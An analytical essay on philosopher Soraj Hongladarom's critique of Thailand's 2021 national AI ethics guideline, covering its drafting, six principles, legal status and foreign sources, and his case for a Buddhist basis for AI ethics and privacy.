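# Soraj Hongladarom on Thailand's AI ethics guidelines and the governance of AI in Thailand

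## What is Thailand's national AI ethics guideline, and who is Soraj Hongladarom?

Soraj Hongladarom is a professor of philosophy at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok who writes on the ethics of technology. In February 2021, the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society submitted Thailand's AI Ethics Guideline, a set of six principles with a long manual, to the cabinet. That July, Hongladarom (2021) published *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline*, which he said was, to his knowledge, the first critical analysis of the guideline. He read the guideline as the work of a country that wants to join the advanced economies and keep its traditional values.

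Soraj Hongladarom came to AI ethics through an earlier interest in how technology fits into Thai life. The biography in The Good Robot's podcast interview *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022) lists him as director of Chulalongkorn's Center for Science, Technology, and Society. It describes his main concern as the role of science and technology in everyday life in developing countries, particularly information technology in Thai education. He edited a volume with Charles Ess on cultural perspectives in information technology ethics, and later wrote a book on AI and robotics from a Buddhist viewpoint. In a profile for the A+ Alliance, a network concerned with feminist AI, he describes his work as theoretical and says he offers new ways of looking at things, which may later turn into concrete policy.

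An AI ethics guideline is a document in which a government, company or professional body sets out how people should build and use AI. Most contain a short list of principles, and some add instructions for applying them. A government's guideline is usually soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that state what people should do but carry no legal penalty. Statutes, by contrast, are passed by parliament and applied by courts, and breaking one can lead to a fine or imprisonment. Someone who ignores soft law risks a bad reputation, or perhaps a lost contract. Ministries can write and revise soft law quickly, which suits a fast-changing technology, and they sometimes use it to test rules before legislation.

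### How the ministry made the guideline

Government, academia and the private sector began working on the text together in 2019, according to the Asia Society, a non-profit. When the ministry presented a first draft, the Bangkok Post reported that Mahidol University and Microsoft Thailand had also worked on it. Microsoft acted as an adviser, a role it had not played in any other Asia-Pacific country. The six principles were already in place, and the ministry planned to hold public forums and focus groups before settling the wording. The minister, Buddhipongse Punnakanta, linked the project to the government's 20-year national strategy and its aim of raising competitiveness. He wanted the guideline to become regulation eventually but set no date.

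Four people in Mahidol's engineering faculty, Kiattisin, Chansutthirangkun and two colleagues (เกียรติสิน, จันสุทธิรางกูร), wrote *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline* for the office of the national digital economy commission, which belongs to the ministry. The Thai text is about 105 pages long and reflects their engineering background. After an opening chapter of principles, it is close to a handbook of IT management, with numbered processes, sample metrics and levels of organisational maturity. Its examples date from the 2010s (AlphaGo, IBM's Watson, Microsoft's failed chatbot Tay), and the newest dated item in its reference list is from May 2019, well before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public.

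By November 2020, the national digital committee, which the prime minister chairs, had approved the principles, and its office planned to ask the cabinet by December to endorse them (OpenGov Asia, 2020). The cabinet considered the guideline on 2 February 2021, and it appears as item 21 of 33 in the official summary of that meeting (Royal Thai Government, 2021). The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society published a 46-page version, *Digital Thailand* (2021), the same year.

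### The six principles

In the full Thai text, the principles consist of nineteen short clauses, each of which uses the word *khuan* (ควร), "should". Only two specify who should act, and in most of the others the grammatical subject is AI.

The guideline's first principle is competitiveness and sustainable development. Under this principle, AI should bring lasting benefit and well-being to people, society, the economy and the environment. It should also make people, the country, the region and the world more competitive and prosperous, and do so fairly. Continuous research should lead to inventions and new industries. In the commentary under this principle, Kiattisin and colleagues cite a combat drone that picks its own targets, made by the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov, as an example of AI that threatens people.

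The second principle is conformity with law, ethics and international standards. Research, design and use should respect privacy, dignity, freedom and human rights, and designers should put human beings at the centre and leave decisions to them. These requirements are familiar, but the principle also includes a clause whose scope is unclear, that AI should not determine the course of a person's life. Read literally, this would rule out COMPAS, the software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, and perhaps automated lending decisions. The glossary does not define the phrase, so each organisation has to decide what it covers.

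Under the principle of transparency and accountability, AI should be explainable and predictable, and it should leave a trail that lets investigators trace a failure to its cause. Researchers, designers, developers, providers and users should each answer for its effects according to their duties. The glossary defines both terms more narrowly. Transparency is the ability to explain past events and processes so that the supervising agency can check them, and the definition doesn't mention the people affected by a decision, although the manual's case study of COMPAS does treat secrecy towards them as a problem. Accountability means that each party compensates only for harm arising from its own share of the work. But if a developer builds a sound model and a client applies it to the wrong population, both may be able to argue that the harm lies outside their share.

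The fourth principle is security and privacy. AI should serve people and never deceive, oppose or threaten them. Its design should guard against attack and protect personal data, life and the environment throughout the system's working life, and people should be able to override it. In one of the two clauses that name who should act, state agencies should work with other countries to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Kiattisin and colleagues give an example of an ordinary security failure, a 2018 breach in which attackers reached more than 100,000 card records of Sears and Delta customers through a supplier's chatbot.

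The fifth principle's Thai title lists equality, diversity, inclusion and fairness, which the English heading shortens to "Fairness". Under this principle, designers should take account of diversity, avoid monopoly and reduce bias, so that AI benefits as many people as possible, and disadvantaged groups above all. It should also be possible to prove that important decisions are fair. Most of the evidence is American, but one case study covers Sertis, a data company working in Thailand, which developed face recognition that still works on people with beards or religious head coverings. The manual presents this as a gain for equality, but the case study doesn't mention that it also aids surveillance. Hongladarom raised that concern when he discussed Thai facial recognition on The Good Robot, where he said the technology can shift the balance of power between state authorities and citizens.

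The last principle is reliability. AI should give accurate and reproducible results, its data should pass quality checks, and users should have a quick way to complain or suggest changes. The Thai example is stronger here. PharmaSafe is a phone application that identifies loose pills from a photograph, using a database of at least 25,000 images. Only verified medical staff can use it, and they choose together from a list of likely matches. The reported accuracy is 95 per cent. At that rate one pill in twenty would be misidentified, so it is important that professionals make the final decision.

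### Whom the guideline addresses

The manual divides its readers into three groups and assigns them 39 components, or areas of work.

The guideline assigns six components to regulators and policy staff, a group that, despite its name, includes senior executives, heads of IT and project managers in private firms as well as government officials. They set an organisation's ethical framework and manage risk, resources and relations with the people affected. They are also expected to set targets for regional competitiveness and track the return on AI investment.

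Researchers, developers and service providers have most of the responsibilities, set out in 28 components that range from staff training to impact assessment and incident handling. For traceability, for example, a developer should record the training data and how the team collected and altered it, the choice of model and algorithm, every change to the code and who made it, and the data the system receives in use. The developer should store these records where nobody can tamper with them.

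The remaining five components are for users, who should learn the basics of AI, check a system's reliability before adopting it, understand their own responsibility, report problems and obey the relevant law. "Users" includes people who are only affected by an AI system. According to its introduction, the manual is meant to make the public aware of its rights, but these five components are almost all things to study or do. A rejected loan applicant, for example, would find advice on reporting feedback but no right to an answer.

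Each organisation chooses which principles to pursue, its role, and a target level of practice from 0 to 5. At level 1 it manages the basics informally, at level 3 it manages them systematically, and at level 5 it measures and keeps improving its practice. A separate scale of harm offers some guidance on choosing a target. Irritation and lost time correspond to level 1, while damage to the wider public, including long-term illness or death, corresponds to level 4.

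Kiattisin and colleagues work through an imaginary case in which a company is developing face analysis to control entry to a building. The company chooses competitiveness, security and privacy, and reliability as its goals, and settles on level 3. All six components for regulators then apply, but only the activities within them that are rated level 3 or below. Setting up an AI ethics board is a level 4 activity, so the company can skip it. Fairness is not among the company's goals, even though the manual's chapter on principles uses face recognition to illustrate bias. The activities that still apply include a policy on diverse training data.

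### Its legal force

Accounts differ on what the cabinet did in February 2021. Kongkachandra (คงคะจันทร์) writes in *แนวทางการวิจัยและพัฒนาปัญญาประดิษฐ์อย่างมีจริยธรรม*, a Thai presentation on ethical AI research, that the cabinet "acknowledged" (รับทราบ, *rap sap*) the guideline. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, the cabinet approved it and required all ministries and agencies to comply. The entry also classifies the guideline as non-binding.

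Cabinet approval sets something in motion, whereas acknowledging an item mostly means taking note of it. That same day, the cabinet approved a draft act creating a new kind of non-criminal fine and sent it on toward parliament. It also acknowledged a response to a Senate committee's report on financial literacy and had the Senate's secretariat informed.

"Acknowledged" is more likely than "approved" to be the correct wording for the guideline. Kongkachandra, who teaches at Thammasat University and is a vice-president of Thailand's AI association, gives the Thai wording and the date. The OECD entry, an English summary from 2025, describes the text as a draft in one line and as active in another. Its use of "approved" may come from the digital committee's approval of the principles the year before. The Royal Thai Government's agenda doesn't help to resolve this because it gives only the guideline's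 title.

On either version, the national guideline is soft law for companies and citizens. The cabinet handled it under "economy and society", while draft acts and ministerial regulations came under "law". A cabinet instruction to ministries, if there was one, would bind officials but give nobody outside the government a claim in court. The text supports this reading, since it uses "should" nineteen times and its levels are self-chosen. "Must" appears in the example of the face-analysis company, but only after the company has picked its own goals.

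Two of the glossary's entries involve binding law. The entry on privacy requires notice and consent before anyone uses personal data, a duty that rests on data protection law and applies whether or not an organisation knows of the guideline. Another entry describes a state supervisor of AI with defined powers and penalties, which require a statute rather than a guideline.

The minister had wanted regulation from the start, and in 2022 Hongladarom similarly called for a code or set of rules "which could be translated into legal mechanisms", strong enough to deter misconduct without crippling innovation. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reports that Thai authorities have since begun drafting a first unified AI law. Narrower guidance has also appeared alongside the national guideline, including *แนวปฏิบัติจริยธรรมด้านปัญญาประดิษฐ์*, an AI ethics guideline that the National Science and Technology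 Development Agency (NSTDA) wrote for its own staff, research partners, tenants and subcontractors.

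## What does he think the guideline borrows, and what is Thai about it?

In 2021, Hongladarom treated the guideline's mix of foreign and Thai elements as a sign of a problem that Thailand had failed to solve, but in 2024 he described its distinctive elements as part of the world's diversity.

### The tension he found in 2021

In his 2021 paper, Hongladarom used the guideline to study Thai politics. Thailand was in the middle of a long political struggle, and he thought a policy document from that period could show how the country was changing and how its officials think about governing ethics. According to the paper's abstract, he traced the guideline's history, interpreted its content in light of recent Thai history, and compared it with some leading guidelines.

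He concluded that the guideline is "ambivalent and paradoxical", like Thailand's wider attempt to modernise. In his view the country has not resolved the tension between joining the advanced economies and keeping its traditional values, and this shows in how the guideline presents its content. He hoped the analysis would help people who draft or revise such documents.

The abstract doesn't specify which traditional values he had in mind, and they are hard to find in the guideline. Neither Buddhism nor any Thai tradition appears in the principles, case studies, glossary or reference list that Kiattisin and colleagues compiled. The closest they come is a remark that AI may produce results that conflict with a particular society's laws and ethics, and so cause social conflict, especially on social media. A Thai example would have fit naturally here, but they used an American one, the 2018 protest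 by more than 3,000 Google employees against a contract to analyse drone video for the US defence department. If the drafters did want to preserve tradition, they expressed that aim only in general words such as "norms" and "virtue".

### What most guidelines share

When work on the guideline began in 2019, many AI ethics documents already shared several values. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 such documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and grouped their values under eleven headings. Five of these appear in more than half of the documents, though none appears in all 84: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy.

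The documents also disagree a good deal about what their shared terms require. Most call for transparency, for example, but some issuers want developers to disclose source code, while others ask for information about data use or a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profits tend to propose audits, whereas companies mostly propose technical solutions.

The table below matches the six Thai principles to the survey's headings. The match is approximate because one Thai principle can cover several headings.

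| Thai principle | Closest headings in the 2019 survey | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness and sustainable development | Beneficence; sustainability | 41; 14 |
| Law, ethics and international standards | Freedom and autonomy; dignity | 34; 13 |
| Transparency and accountability | Transparency; responsibility | 73; 60 |
| Security and privacy | Non-maleficence; privacy | 60; 47 |
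| Fairness | Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Reliability | Trust (a loose match) | 28 |

The Thai guideline includes all five of the most common values. Competitiveness is the only value in it that is not covered by any of the terms Jobin and colleagues list under their headings.

Hongladarom (2024), in *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, mistakenly describes the 84 documents as coming from the West and Japan. Besides four documents from Japan, the survey includes one each from India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and several from international bodies. He had listed the other Asian and Gulf countries himself in a January 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review. The error makes little difference to his argument, since the eight Asian and Gulf documents are still a small share of the 84, and the United States and Britain together produced 34.

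China and Thailand are missing from the survey. The researchers included only documents in five European languages and stopped collecting in April 2019, a month before the Beijing AI Principles came out. Later surveys are larger but show a similar imbalance. A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and again found no principle common to all of them, and the global south was underrepresented. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines, of which 11.5 per cent came from Asia, according to Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*.

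### The guideline's own sources

The reference list in the full Thai text has 27 entries, and 25 of them are foreign. They include the OECD's recommendation on AI, the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, the Beijing AI Principles, a proposed framework from Singapore and a set of principles from Dubai. Microsoft, which advised the ministry, has three entries, more than any other organisation.

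One of the Microsoft texts, the book *The Future Computed*, sets out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. All six reappear in the last four Thai principles, sometimes in the same pairs. The drafters may not have copied them from Microsoft, because the same values were in wide circulation by 2019. Still, anything distinctively Thai is more likely to be in the other two principles, competitiveness and conformity with law and ethics.

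Even the competitiveness principle has a likely foreign model. The OECD's recommendation begins with "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". The Thai guideline's first heading also includes sustainable development and well-being, but has competitiveness in place of inclusive growth. The drafters' list also includes a White House order of February 2019 on maintaining American leadership in AI, so they had at least one foreign precedent for treating AI as a matter of national advantage.

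The two Thai entries are the government's 20-year national strategy and the ministry's strategic plan for 2020–2024. Kiattisin and colleagues cite the strategy's aim of using digital technology, data and AI to make industry and services more competitive, and the plan's promotion of investment in AI and connected devices. Judging by these references, the drafters' main Thai source was economic planning rather than religion or moral tradition.

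Two of the five case studies add some local content because they concern companies working in Thailand. One is about PharmaSafe, a pill-identification app that responds to a Thai problem. According to the manual, 40 per cent of patients who take medicine home use it incorrectly, partly because nobody can identify pills that have lost their label. The app relies on a Microsoft pattern-recognition algorithm, so its technology is less local.

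### Universal wording and local meaning

Hongladarom might reply that a list of sources doesn't settle what is Thai about the guideline, because a borrowed phrase can acquire a new meaning. In *Non-western AI ethics guidelines* (2023), he and his research assistant Jerd Bandasak tried to survey every non-Western guideline available in English or Thai. The abstract doesn't give the number of guidelines or any other selection criteria. They found that the guidelines are "superficially universal", meaning that they use the same language as Western guidelines but, on closer reading, contain unusual cultural elements.

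The choice of languages may have affected this result. A Chinese or Arab organisation that publishes its guideline in English is probably writing partly for foreign readers, so it has reason to use terms they know. Guidelines that exist only in Chinese, Arabic or Indonesian might look less universal. This limit does not apply to Thai guidelines, which the two researchers could read in the original.

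Their main example is the instruction "Be ethical", which many non-Western guidelines contain without explaining what it requires. The Thai guideline fits this description fairly well. One of its principles is that AI should conform to ethics, but its glossary doesn't define ethics, though it does define fairness, privacy and reliability. The rights listed in the same clause are all familiar from international documents, so the drafters specified only the international content. A Thai reader may know what "ethics" and "virtue" mean without an explanation, and the two researchers presumably had this kind of background in mind. The drafters may also have had nothing particular in mind, and it's impossible to tell from the wording alone.

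"Harmony" is a clearer case. In his 2024 essay, Hongladarom says that one Chinese guideline includes it among its principles. He doesn't name the guideline, but the Beijing AI Principles fit, since the Bangkok Post reported in *Will AI be guided by Western or Asian values* that their drafters stressed the need for harmony and cooperation in developing AI. The Thai drafters listed this text among their references and borrowed from it, but none of their nineteen clauses includes harmony, the value that makes the Beijing text recognisably Asian.

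Hongladarom also uses an example from the political theorist Michael Walzer to explain how people can use the same word but mean different things by it. Someone who sees foreign protesters on television with signs calling for "justice" may sympathise with them, but would probably disagree with them about what justice requires in detail. The Thai glossary's definition of transparency, which leaves out the people affected, illustrates this well, though it seems to reflect an official's view of regulation more than any traditional value.

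### Is competitiveness an ethical principle?

The competitiveness principle is Hongladarom's main example of what is Thai about the guideline. In the 2024 essay, he summarises it as a requirement that AI "must be used to enhance the economic competitiveness of the country", and wonders how this could count as an ethical principle. The question is reasonable, because an ethical principle usually sets out what people owe to others, even when this goes against their own interests. Competitiveness is an advantage over others, and companies and governments already have strong reasons to pursue it.

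His summary is narrower than the Thai wording, though. The principle puts well-being (*khwam phasuk*, ความผาสุก) before competitiveness, and it extends the competitive gains beyond the country to the region and the world. The whole world can hardly become more competitive, so the drafters may have meant something like more productive or prosperous. On that reading, much of the principle is ordinary beneficence, which appears in about half of the documents Jobin and colleagues surveyed.

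The commentary under the principle also contains an ethical idea that Hongladarom doesn't mention in the essay. Most of the commentary is about harmful uses of AI, particularly the race between the United States, China and Russia to build autonomous weapons. The Thai word for this race, *kan khaengkhan* (การแข่งขัน), is also part of the word for competitiveness. Kiattisin and colleagues conclude that researchers, developers and regulators should aim for lasting benefit and for constructive and fair competition. They therefore make a moral distinction between acceptable and dangerous competition, though they don't develop it.

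Other parts of the manual support his suspicion. In the PharmaSafe case study, the drafters count it in the app's favour that the business operates in a competitive market, has no monopoly, and keeps developing so that it can survive. Avoiding monopoly may be a matter of fairness, but survival is a commercial goal. The drafters also tell organisations to choose their target level of ethical practice in line with their objectives and business competitiveness. A company could use this to justify a lower level when a higher one would put it at a disadvantage. Competitiveness would then limit how seriously the company takes the other five principles.

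Hongladarom writes that economic development has dominated official language in Thailand for decades, so it is understandable that officials thought of it first when they asked what AI should do. Other sources support this. The Asia Society notes that AI was an integral part of the science and technology policy in Thailand's Twelfth National Economic and Social Development Plan, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The minister had tied the guideline to competitiveness, and VietnamPlus reported that he expected wide use of AI in the industries targeted by Thailand 4.0, the government's programme for a high-technology economy.

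This explains why the principle is in the guideline, but not whether it belongs there. The drafters may have sincerely believed it was an ethical principle, as Hongladarom thinks they did, and still have been wrong. The explanation may also generalise too much about Thai officials. The 2022 guideline from NSTDA, another state body, begins with privacy, followed by security and safety, reliability, fairness, and transparency. NSTDA's research ethics office produced that text, whereas the national guideline came from a ministry responsible for the digital economy. The organisations' responsibilities may explain the difference between the guidelines better than a shared national outlook does.

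### From criticism to acceptance

Hongladarom's tone changed between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 he described a paradox and a lack of success. In 2023 he and Bandasak wrote of "interestingly unique cultural elements". In 2024 he raised a doubt about competitiveness, but soon added that the drafters may have acted in good faith and that such differences are "all to be celebrated". The audience may explain some of this change. The 2021 paper appeared in an academic journal on technology ethics, while the 2024 essay was a short feature for Buddhistdoor Global, a Buddhist website, after a conference in Taipei.

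The accounts are partly compatible because in 2021 he was mainly asking whether the guideline resolves a conflict, and in 2024 why it contains what it does. He could understand why officials wrote it as they did and still think they wrote it badly.

His accounts of what is Thai are harder to reconcile. The 2021 abstract contrasts traditional values with the ambition to join the advanced economies, and competitiveness would seem to belong with that ambition. By 2024, he uses competitiveness as his example of how Thailand differs from other countries. The later view fits the guideline better, because the guideline's only Thai references are development plans. But if the wish to catch up economically is an established part of official Thai culture, the contrast between modernisation and tradition is less sharp than he had suggested.

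Treating variety as good in itself also makes it difficult to criticise any principle that a government chooses. A ministry could put social order first and defend this as local culture. Hongladarom doesn't go that far. In the same essay he complains that AI guidelines lack a theory, and that without one nobody can see why a particular principle is there. His own Buddhist proposal would allow him to ask whether making Thailand more competitive reduces suffering. He doesn't ask this in the essay, and says only that the drafters' choice of competitiveness as a principle is understandable.

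## Would a Buddhist basis suit Thailand better?

A Buddhist basis would probably make AI ethics easier to explain to most Thais. It is less clear that it would settle what the rules should require, or that people of other faiths would have a reason to accept it. Hongladarom makes the case most directly in his 2024 essay, which offers Buddhist ethics as the theory that AI guidelines lack. He was still working on the subject in May 2026, when he gave an online lecture on Buddhism and AI for Mahidol University (2026), which listed him as a member of the International Buddhist Studies College at Mahachulalongkornrajavidyalaya University.

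### The argument

Hongladarom begins with what he calls "instabilities" in existing guidelines. People may share a word such as "justice" but disagree about what it means, as in Michael Walzer's example of foreign protesters, and the guidelines don't explain local principles such as competitiveness. He accepts that drafters aren't writing for philosophers, but he thinks they must have some theory in mind because so many of them arrived at the same principles. He thinks philosophers should make that theory explicit. But copying would explain the similarity just as well, and the Thai drafters included the OECD's and Microsoft's principles in their reference list.

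Hongladarom then rejects the main Western ethical theories. Kant derived moral duties from reason, and Hongladarom finds this too formal and abstract for Asia, whose ethical tradition he describes as the opposite. Utilitarians judge actions by the pleasure or benefit they produce, which in his view leaves out what makes a life meaningful. He is more sympathetic to virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, but thinks Buddhists have a clearer programme for becoming good because they also have a developed theory of reality.

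Only the objection to Kant has much to do with Asia. The objection that utilitarians overlook meaning would apply in Europe too. Hongladarom gave a better reason for a Buddhist basis in an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle (2021). He said that ethical practices can't become established among people who find the underlying beliefs foreign, and that telling Thais to respect privacy because individuals are autonomous "sounds quite foreign to them".

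A survey could test this claim about what motivates people, but he cites none. His own work also suggests that the claim may become less true, since the young Thais who protested in 2020 may not find the language of rights foreign. In *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, Hongladarom (2021) describes a traditional Thai view on which people with more power get more privacy. He argues that Thais are moving away from this view towards equal rights, and he cites the protests as evidence that the younger generation wants a more egalitarian society.

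Hongladarom's argument for a Buddhist basis starts from the premise that all sentient beings want to be happy and avoid suffering. Buddhists trace suffering to people's mistaken view of themselves and the things they want as fixed and separate. According to the teaching of emptiness, nothing has a fixed nature of its own, and everything exists only in dependence on other things. Buddhists apply this to people in the doctrine of non-self, which is that there is no permanent self behind a changing body and mind. Someone who accepts this has less reason to put their own suffering ahead of other people's. On The Good Robot, Hongladarom described becoming compassionate as learning to see a world in which all things are connected, rather than one "populated by ego".

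He also argues that because all cultures live in the same material world, an ethic that rests on how the world really is could be the "fulcrum" on which they agree. Nobody would have to use Buddhist terms. He compares this to meditation apps, which can teach people to meditate without mentioning Buddhism.

This is the weakest step in Hongladarom's argument. People can share a material world and still disagree about what matters in it. The shared world is also not the same thing as emptiness, which conflicts with what many Christians and Muslims believe about the soul. Emptiness makes his theory distinctive, but many people won't accept it. If he drops it along with the vocabulary, his remaining premise is that everyone wants happiness and wants to avoid suffering, which a utilitarian would also accept.

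Hongladarom can distinguish his view from utilitarianism because he counts more than pain as suffering. He includes *saṅkhāradukkhatā*, the unsatisfactoriness of an existence in which everything depends on conditions. But a regulator would find this much harder to assess than injuries or lost income. Like "justice" in Walzer's example, "suffering" can also mean different things to different people. A police chief may count public disorder as suffering, while a protester may count police surveillance.

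### What would change in practice

His clearest example is facial recognition, which he discusses in *What Buddhism Can Do for AI Ethics*, his 2021 article for MIT Technology Review. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), he argues that people should use the technology only if they can show that it reduces suffering, and should not use it to surveil and oppress.

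Suppose the police want to install face-recognition cameras in a railway station. Under a conventional guideline, they would test the system's accuracy on different groups, secure the data and inform passengers. They could do all this and still fail Hongladarom's test, which requires evidence that the cameras benefit people, for instance by helping to find missing children. But the test is less helpful when either choice could lead to suffering. If the cameras find lost children and also lead to the arrest of peaceful protesters, somebody still has to weigh one against the other, and the premise that everyone wants to avoid suffering provides no method for doing so.

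Hongladarom also asks the people who build and run such systems to practise self-cultivation, which he explained on The Good Robot as training one's actions, speech and mind. People practise not harming others, not lying and not stealing, and they remind themselves of these principles often enough to catch a bad thought before it turns into speech or action. Ideally, a developer tempted to leave an awkward error rate out of a report would notice the temptation before acting on it.

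The national guideline's manual lets a company choose a target level of ethical practice and stop there, whereas self-cultivation continues until the end of suffering. The reviewer in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* thought self-cultivation could make principles "more actionable", which is plausible but untested. A well-intentioned developer may still be under pressure from a manager to meet a deadline, and Hongladarom himself wants enforceable rules as well.

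A Buddhist basis would change the written rules less. Hongladarom conceded on The Good Robot that a code derived from Buddhist ethics would "not look terribly different" from those of the EU or other Western institutions. It would still include privacy, transparency and accountability. He said Buddhists could give such codes more substance by paying more attention to inclusiveness, social injustice and inequality. But most of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed already include justice and fairness, and the Thai guideline already gives priority to disadvantaged groups. Self-cultivation is more likely to add something new.

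The reduction of suffering may be another. Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, compared ten non-Western concepts with four lists of Western principles. He judged that the Buddhist aim of reducing pain was fully compatible with Western AI ethics but not yet represented in it. That overstates the gap, since two of the lists include non-maleficence or "do no harm".

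The bigger difference is whose suffering counts. "All sentient beings" includes animals, while the Thai guideline puts human beings at the centre. Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, writes in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* that no major framework deals systematically with ethics between species. A Buddhist regulator might also consider how an automated poultry farm affects the chickens. Hongladarom doesn't pursue the question of animals in the 2024 essay, where he soon moves from sentient beings to people.

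His book *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) offers an ideal for the technology itself, "machine enlightenment". According to the publisher's description, this ideal combines the realisation that all things are interdependent with a commitment to relieve all beings of suffering. The phrase is a metaphor, and he told The Good Robot that it would be absurd to say machines can become enlightened now. Buddhists aim for enlightenment even though they may not reach it in one lifetime, and he wants engineers to aim for perfectly good technology in the same way. Such technology would both work well and be ethical, two senses of "good" for which Thai has separate words.

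Engineers may not find this specific enough, since Hongladarom himself says they prefer something they can easily grasp and put into an algorithm. James Hughes (2021) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*. Booksellers' pages quote a passage from that journal that describes Hongladarom as widely familiar with the literature and as using Buddhist ideas to provide "pointers" to ethical AI. "Pointers" seems about right for an ideal of this kind. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a more literal approach, with one prompt that instructs a language model to make the relief of suffering its main criterion and to apply rules flexibly.

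### Privacy without a permanent self

Hongladarom defends privacy on different grounds from Western writers, who often base it on the dignity and autonomy of the individual. That basis is awkward for a Buddhist who denies that there is a permanent self. In *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy* (2016), he instead treats privacy as a "skillful means", the Buddhist term for the Buddha's practice of adapting his teaching to each student. On this view, people should respect privacy because it helps to bring about the kind of society they want. He told Tricycle that privacy is necessary if we value democracy and equality, and that it isn't valuable on its own.

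Hongladarom takes his practical approach from the Cula Malunkya Sutta, a discourse in which the Buddha describes a man shot with a poisoned arrow who refuses treatment until he knows who shot him. Hongladarom argues that people should deal with an emergency first, and that the authorities need practical guidelines while philosophers continue to debate the foundations of privacy.

Soraj judges data collection by whether it is *kusala*, meaning beneficial to all and in keeping with Buddhist teachings, especially on compassion. A social media company would have to show that it doesn't harm its users and that it improves their welfare, which he admits is difficult. When Tricycle asked about a Google plan for more private tracking, he said it depended on the company's motive. He added that people would have to infer the motive from evidence and consequences, so in practice a regulator would still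 be judging conduct.

Other Buddhist arguments are less favourable to privacy. Ziesche summarises one that says privacy concerns are unfounded because there is no personal identity to protect. This doesn't follow, because something can depend on convention and still matter. In his paper on Ess, Hongladarom borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. A 100-baht note is physically a piece of paper, worth a hundred baht only because the Bank of Thailand guarantees it, but people still mind losing one. Similarly, a loss of privacy can harm a person who has no permanent self, for example if a leaked message sends them to prison.

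A more careful argument is that privacy has no intrinsic value and that what counts as private depends on the context. Hongladarom could accept this but might disagree about its implications. Buddhists regard craving as a cause of suffering, so some may see targeted advertising as a bigger problem than data collection. A company could keep everyone's data safe and still profit by making people want more. Hongladarom is more concerned with power. He describes privacy as a shield against people who have too much power, and doubts that democracy can survive without that protection. Power seems the more urgent concern in Thailand, where he worries about the state's use of facial recognition.

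An argument that defends privacy as a means to democracy persuades only people who want democracy. A minister who puts order first could accept everything Hongladarom says about non-self and still approve surveillance cameras. To say that the minister is wrong, Hongladarom needs norms that apply regardless of what the minister values.

### Where shared norms come from

Hongladarom has given two accounts of such norms, and they are hard to combine. In a 2023 paper, he and Bandasak argue that what people call universal in the ethics of technology comes from the desire of many cultures to live and work together, not from a "culture-transcendent standard of morality".

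Hongladarom had developed a similar view in his 2021 paper on Charles Ess, who argues that different moral outlooks should converge on a single point. Ess calls this *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "toward one". Hongladarom illustrates it with the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what the animal is like. For him, the elephant is the set of beliefs and values that dominates global society at a given time. Countries adjust their norms so that they can keep trading and communicating with each other. Since the belief in equal rights prevails today, he concludes that respecting everyone's privacy is right.

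One objection is that this makes morality depend too much on circumstances. Hongladarom imagines a machine that returns Europe to the Middle Ages. He concedes that the belief in equal privacy would disappear along with modern society, but denies that this makes the right invalid now. He also considers China's Social Credit System and the traditional Thai view of privacy, which suggest that liberal norms don't dominate the world. He replies that even opponents of liberalism argue within a modern world that liberal ideas have shaped, and that both sides of the debate are part of that world's social reality.

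But if the case for equal privacy and the case against it both belong to the reality that grounds our norms, we can't use that reality to decide which is right. The minister who wants the cameras could say that his view is part of that reality too.

In the 2024 essay, Hongladarom appeals to a different kind of reality. He writes that suffering comes from misunderstanding the true nature of things, and that people can escape it permanently only by correcting that misunderstanding. If he is right, this holds whatever any culture wants. Suppose all governments agreed to let companies use AI to stimulate as much craving as possible, and cooperated happily. It is hard to say what would be wrong with this on the 2023 account, but on the 2024 account they would all be misunderstanding the true nature of things.

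The two accounts might answer different questions. The wish to cooperate could explain why cultures look for shared norms, and the facts about suffering could explain which norms are worth having. The paper on Ess shows signs of both ideas. In it, Hongladarom calls the good life "objectively good for everyone, even though some might not believe it", but he also says that current conditions determine the objective moral truth only for the time being. If some people can be wrong about the good life, presumably everyone in a given period can be too. The 2024 account gives critics of a government a stronger basis for their criticism, but they would first have to defend a disputed theory of reality.

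### Thais who are not Buddhist

Hongladarom told The Good Robot that 95 per cent of Thais are Buddhist. That leaves more than three million who are not, many of them Muslims. He responds to worries about other faiths by saying that nobody needs to become a Buddhist. Making everyone convert, he says, is "patently impossible" and contrary to the Buddha's intention. He also thinks that religions have much in common. He says that believers who want communion with God still have to behave ethically, and that someone who shuts out other people also shuts out God.

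This answers a fear of conversion, but a Muslim citizen might agree that AI should reduce suffering and still object to a state that justifies its rules with the majority's religion. Removing the Buddhist vocabulary doesn't fully meet this objection. People can judge a meditation app by whether it works for them, but they are entitled to know the reasons behind a public rule, and here those reasons would still be Buddhist.

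Muslim scholars have also proposed their own basis for AI ethics. Ziesche describes a proposal to use *maqāṣid*, an Islamic legal doctrine that ranks essentials (religion, life, progeny, property and intellect) above lesser needs and optional improvements. A Buddhist and a Muslim using these two approaches could agree that a medical system must not endanger patients. They might disagree about a chatbot that comforts grieving users but weakens their faith, because protecting religion is an essential aim in *maqāṣid* but has no separate place in the Buddhist approach.

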